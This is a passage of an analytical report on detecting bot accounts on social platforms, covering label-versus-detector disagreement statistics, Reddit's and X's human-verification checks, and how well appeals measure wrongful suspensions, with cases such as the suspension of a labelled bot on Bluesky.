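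The timing supports the staff's description. The scheduled posts appear within seconds of the hour, while the replies come at irregular times on weekdays and address the customer's question. If such replies arrived within seconds of the question, at any time of night, a language model would probably be writing and sending them. Slower replies are weaker evidence that a person is writing, because a program can delay its replies. "Hybrid" describes the account best, and neither the missing label nor the middling score is clearly a mistake.

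### Disagreement across a population

Nobody can work through thousands of accounts like this, but the total number of disagreements can be broken down by type of account. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's 10,000 accounts are automated and that 200 of these declare it. Suppose also that a detector flags 40% of the declared bots, 60% of the undeclared bots and 5% of the humans.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
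|---|---|---|---|
| Declared bots | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Undeclared bots | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Humans | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,010 | 8,990 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 1,010 accounts, and only 80 of them carry a label. Labels and flags disagree on 1,050 accounts: 120 declared bots that the detector missed, 450 humans it wrongly flagged and 480 undeclared bots it correctly flagged. In almost half the disagreements, the detector is right and the label is missing. Another 320 undeclared bots have neither a label nor a flag, so they count as agreements even though the detector missed them.

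A perfect detector would flag all 1,000 bots and no humans, and it would still disagree with the labels on the 800 undeclared bots. A detector that flagged nobody would disagree on only 200 accounts. Anyone who graded detectors by their agreement with labels would therefore prefer the useless one:

| Detector | Disagreements | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 200 | 98% | 0 |
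| The detector in the example | 1,050 | 89.5% | 0.10 |
| Perfect | 800 | 92% | 0.31 |

Kappa at least puts the three in the right order, but 0.31 would normally look like a poor result.

More labelling might not reduce the disagreement much. If half of the undeclared bots adopted the label and all the scores stayed the same, 240 disagreements would disappear, because the detector had already flagged those bots. But 160 new ones would appear, from newly labelled bots that the detector hadn't flagged, so the total would fall only from 1,050 to 970.

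In this population, a flag raises the chance that an unlabelled account is a bot from 8% (800 of 9,800) to 52% (480 of 930), which is reason to review the account but hardly enough to suspend it.

### Asking suspects to prove that they are human

Reddit and X now ask some suspicious accounts to show that a person is using them. Reddit announced its checks in March 2026, together with the App label. Signs of automation, such as very fast posting, can trigger a check, and an account that fails may face restrictions. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit expects the checks to be rare and is starting with Face ID and passkeys, digital keys that users typically unlock on their own devices. Reddit is also considering outside services that use biometrics or government ID.

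X introduced "liveness checks" in October 2026 for accounts that its systems flag for "unusual or automated-looking activity" (X, quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). Users must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). X plans to let people wave a hand in front of the camera instead.

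Passing such a check shows that a person was present at that moment, but it doesn't rule out software. An operator can look into the camera and then restart the program, and one person may be able to pass for many accounts. Biometric Update reported that Reddit acknowledged passkeys don't prove individuality and show only that "a human probably did something". Hybrid accounts can pass honestly. In an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, Huffman said he wants to know whether a human is using Reddit "regardless of the tooling you're using", so Reddit isn't trying to establish that no software is involved.

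Failing doesn't prove automation either. A person may have no suitable phone, refuse to send a video of their face, or never see the request because they have stopped using the account.

The checks can still be useful as a second stage. Suppose the platform in the example checks all 930 flagged accounts that have no label, 90% of the humans pass, and a third of the bots pass because their operators complete the check for them. Then 365 accounts fail, of which 45 (12%) are human, compared with 48% of the suspects before the check. But 160 (28%) of the 565 accounts that pass are bots, so passing does not prove that a person runs the account.

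Bier, X's head of product, warned that an account would probably face suspension "if a human is not tapping on the screen", Social Media Today reported. Taken literally, that would include the labelled bots that X allows, so he presumably meant unauthorised automation. A selfie check can't enforce this standard, because it lasts a few seconds and can't show whether a person or a program operates the account for the rest of the day.

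### Errors, appeals and wrongful suspensions

Neither Reddit nor X appears to publish an error rate for these checks. In its EU transparency report, X uses the numbers of appeals and successful appeals to represent the possible error rate of its moderation as a whole. X also says that people review a sample of what a new automated rule catches before the company launches it. This is a sensible way to measure precision, but X doesn't say how precise a rule must be before it launches.

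Appeals are a poor way to estimate how often suspensions are wrong. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the wrongly suspended users and 40 of the others appeal, and the platform restores 50 accounts, all of them wrongly suspended. Half the appeals have succeeded, although only 10% of the suspensions were wrong. Dividing the successful appeals by all suspensions gives 5%, which is too low.

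The large published figures have this problem, and they also cover every kind of moderation. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own systems. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, but not X, Reddit or Bluesky. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), between April 2025 and March 2026 it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. People who take a dispute to an outside body probably have better cases than most, so 59% is not the share of all decisions that were wrong.

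Even a low error rate can affect many people. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, so if 1% of those removals were mistakes, that would be 1,000 accounts a day.

*A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bug may have led to about 8,200 wrongful bans on the chat platform from May 2026 onwards. This is the largest recent count of mistaken bans, but there is no evidence that the bug involved bot detection.

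The evidence from X is more relevant but weaker. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in May 2026 some users complained that X had stopped them from posting or replying, with a message that their request "looks like it might be automated". X almost certainly blocked them because it suspected automation. It is less certain that all of them were wrongly suspected, because the report relies on their own complaints. There is also no count of how many people were affected.

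In July, while X was removing 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate their replies, it notified one user that his account was spam. He asked for a review and got his account back about 12 hours later, according to his post in Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. The quick reversal suggests that X agreed it had made a mistake. One case isn't enough to tell how many of the 42,000 removals were wrong, and the notice was about spam rather than automation.

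Bluesky suspended Amebo on the first day of ATmosphereConf, a conference on Bluesky's protocol held in Vancouver in March 2026, even though the account was openly labelled as a bot. Amebo used Anthropic's Claude model to answer questions about the conference. *ATmosphereConf 2026* (astral100, 2026) reports that it was back by the second day, without an explanation. In a later post, astral100 added that the bot's creator had appealed, received no response and opened a backup account.

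Both reports of the Amebo case come from the same AI agent, which followed the conference remotely and has an interest in how Bluesky treats labelled bots. Neither quotes Bluesky or the bot's creator. The suspension is plausible, but its cause is unknown. astral100 argues that labels expose honest bots to enforcement while undeclared ones escape, and contrasts Amebo with the two accounts that had refused the label and were still online. Three accounts are far too few to show this pattern. A new account that replies to many strangers on its first day could trigger a spam filter with or without a label.
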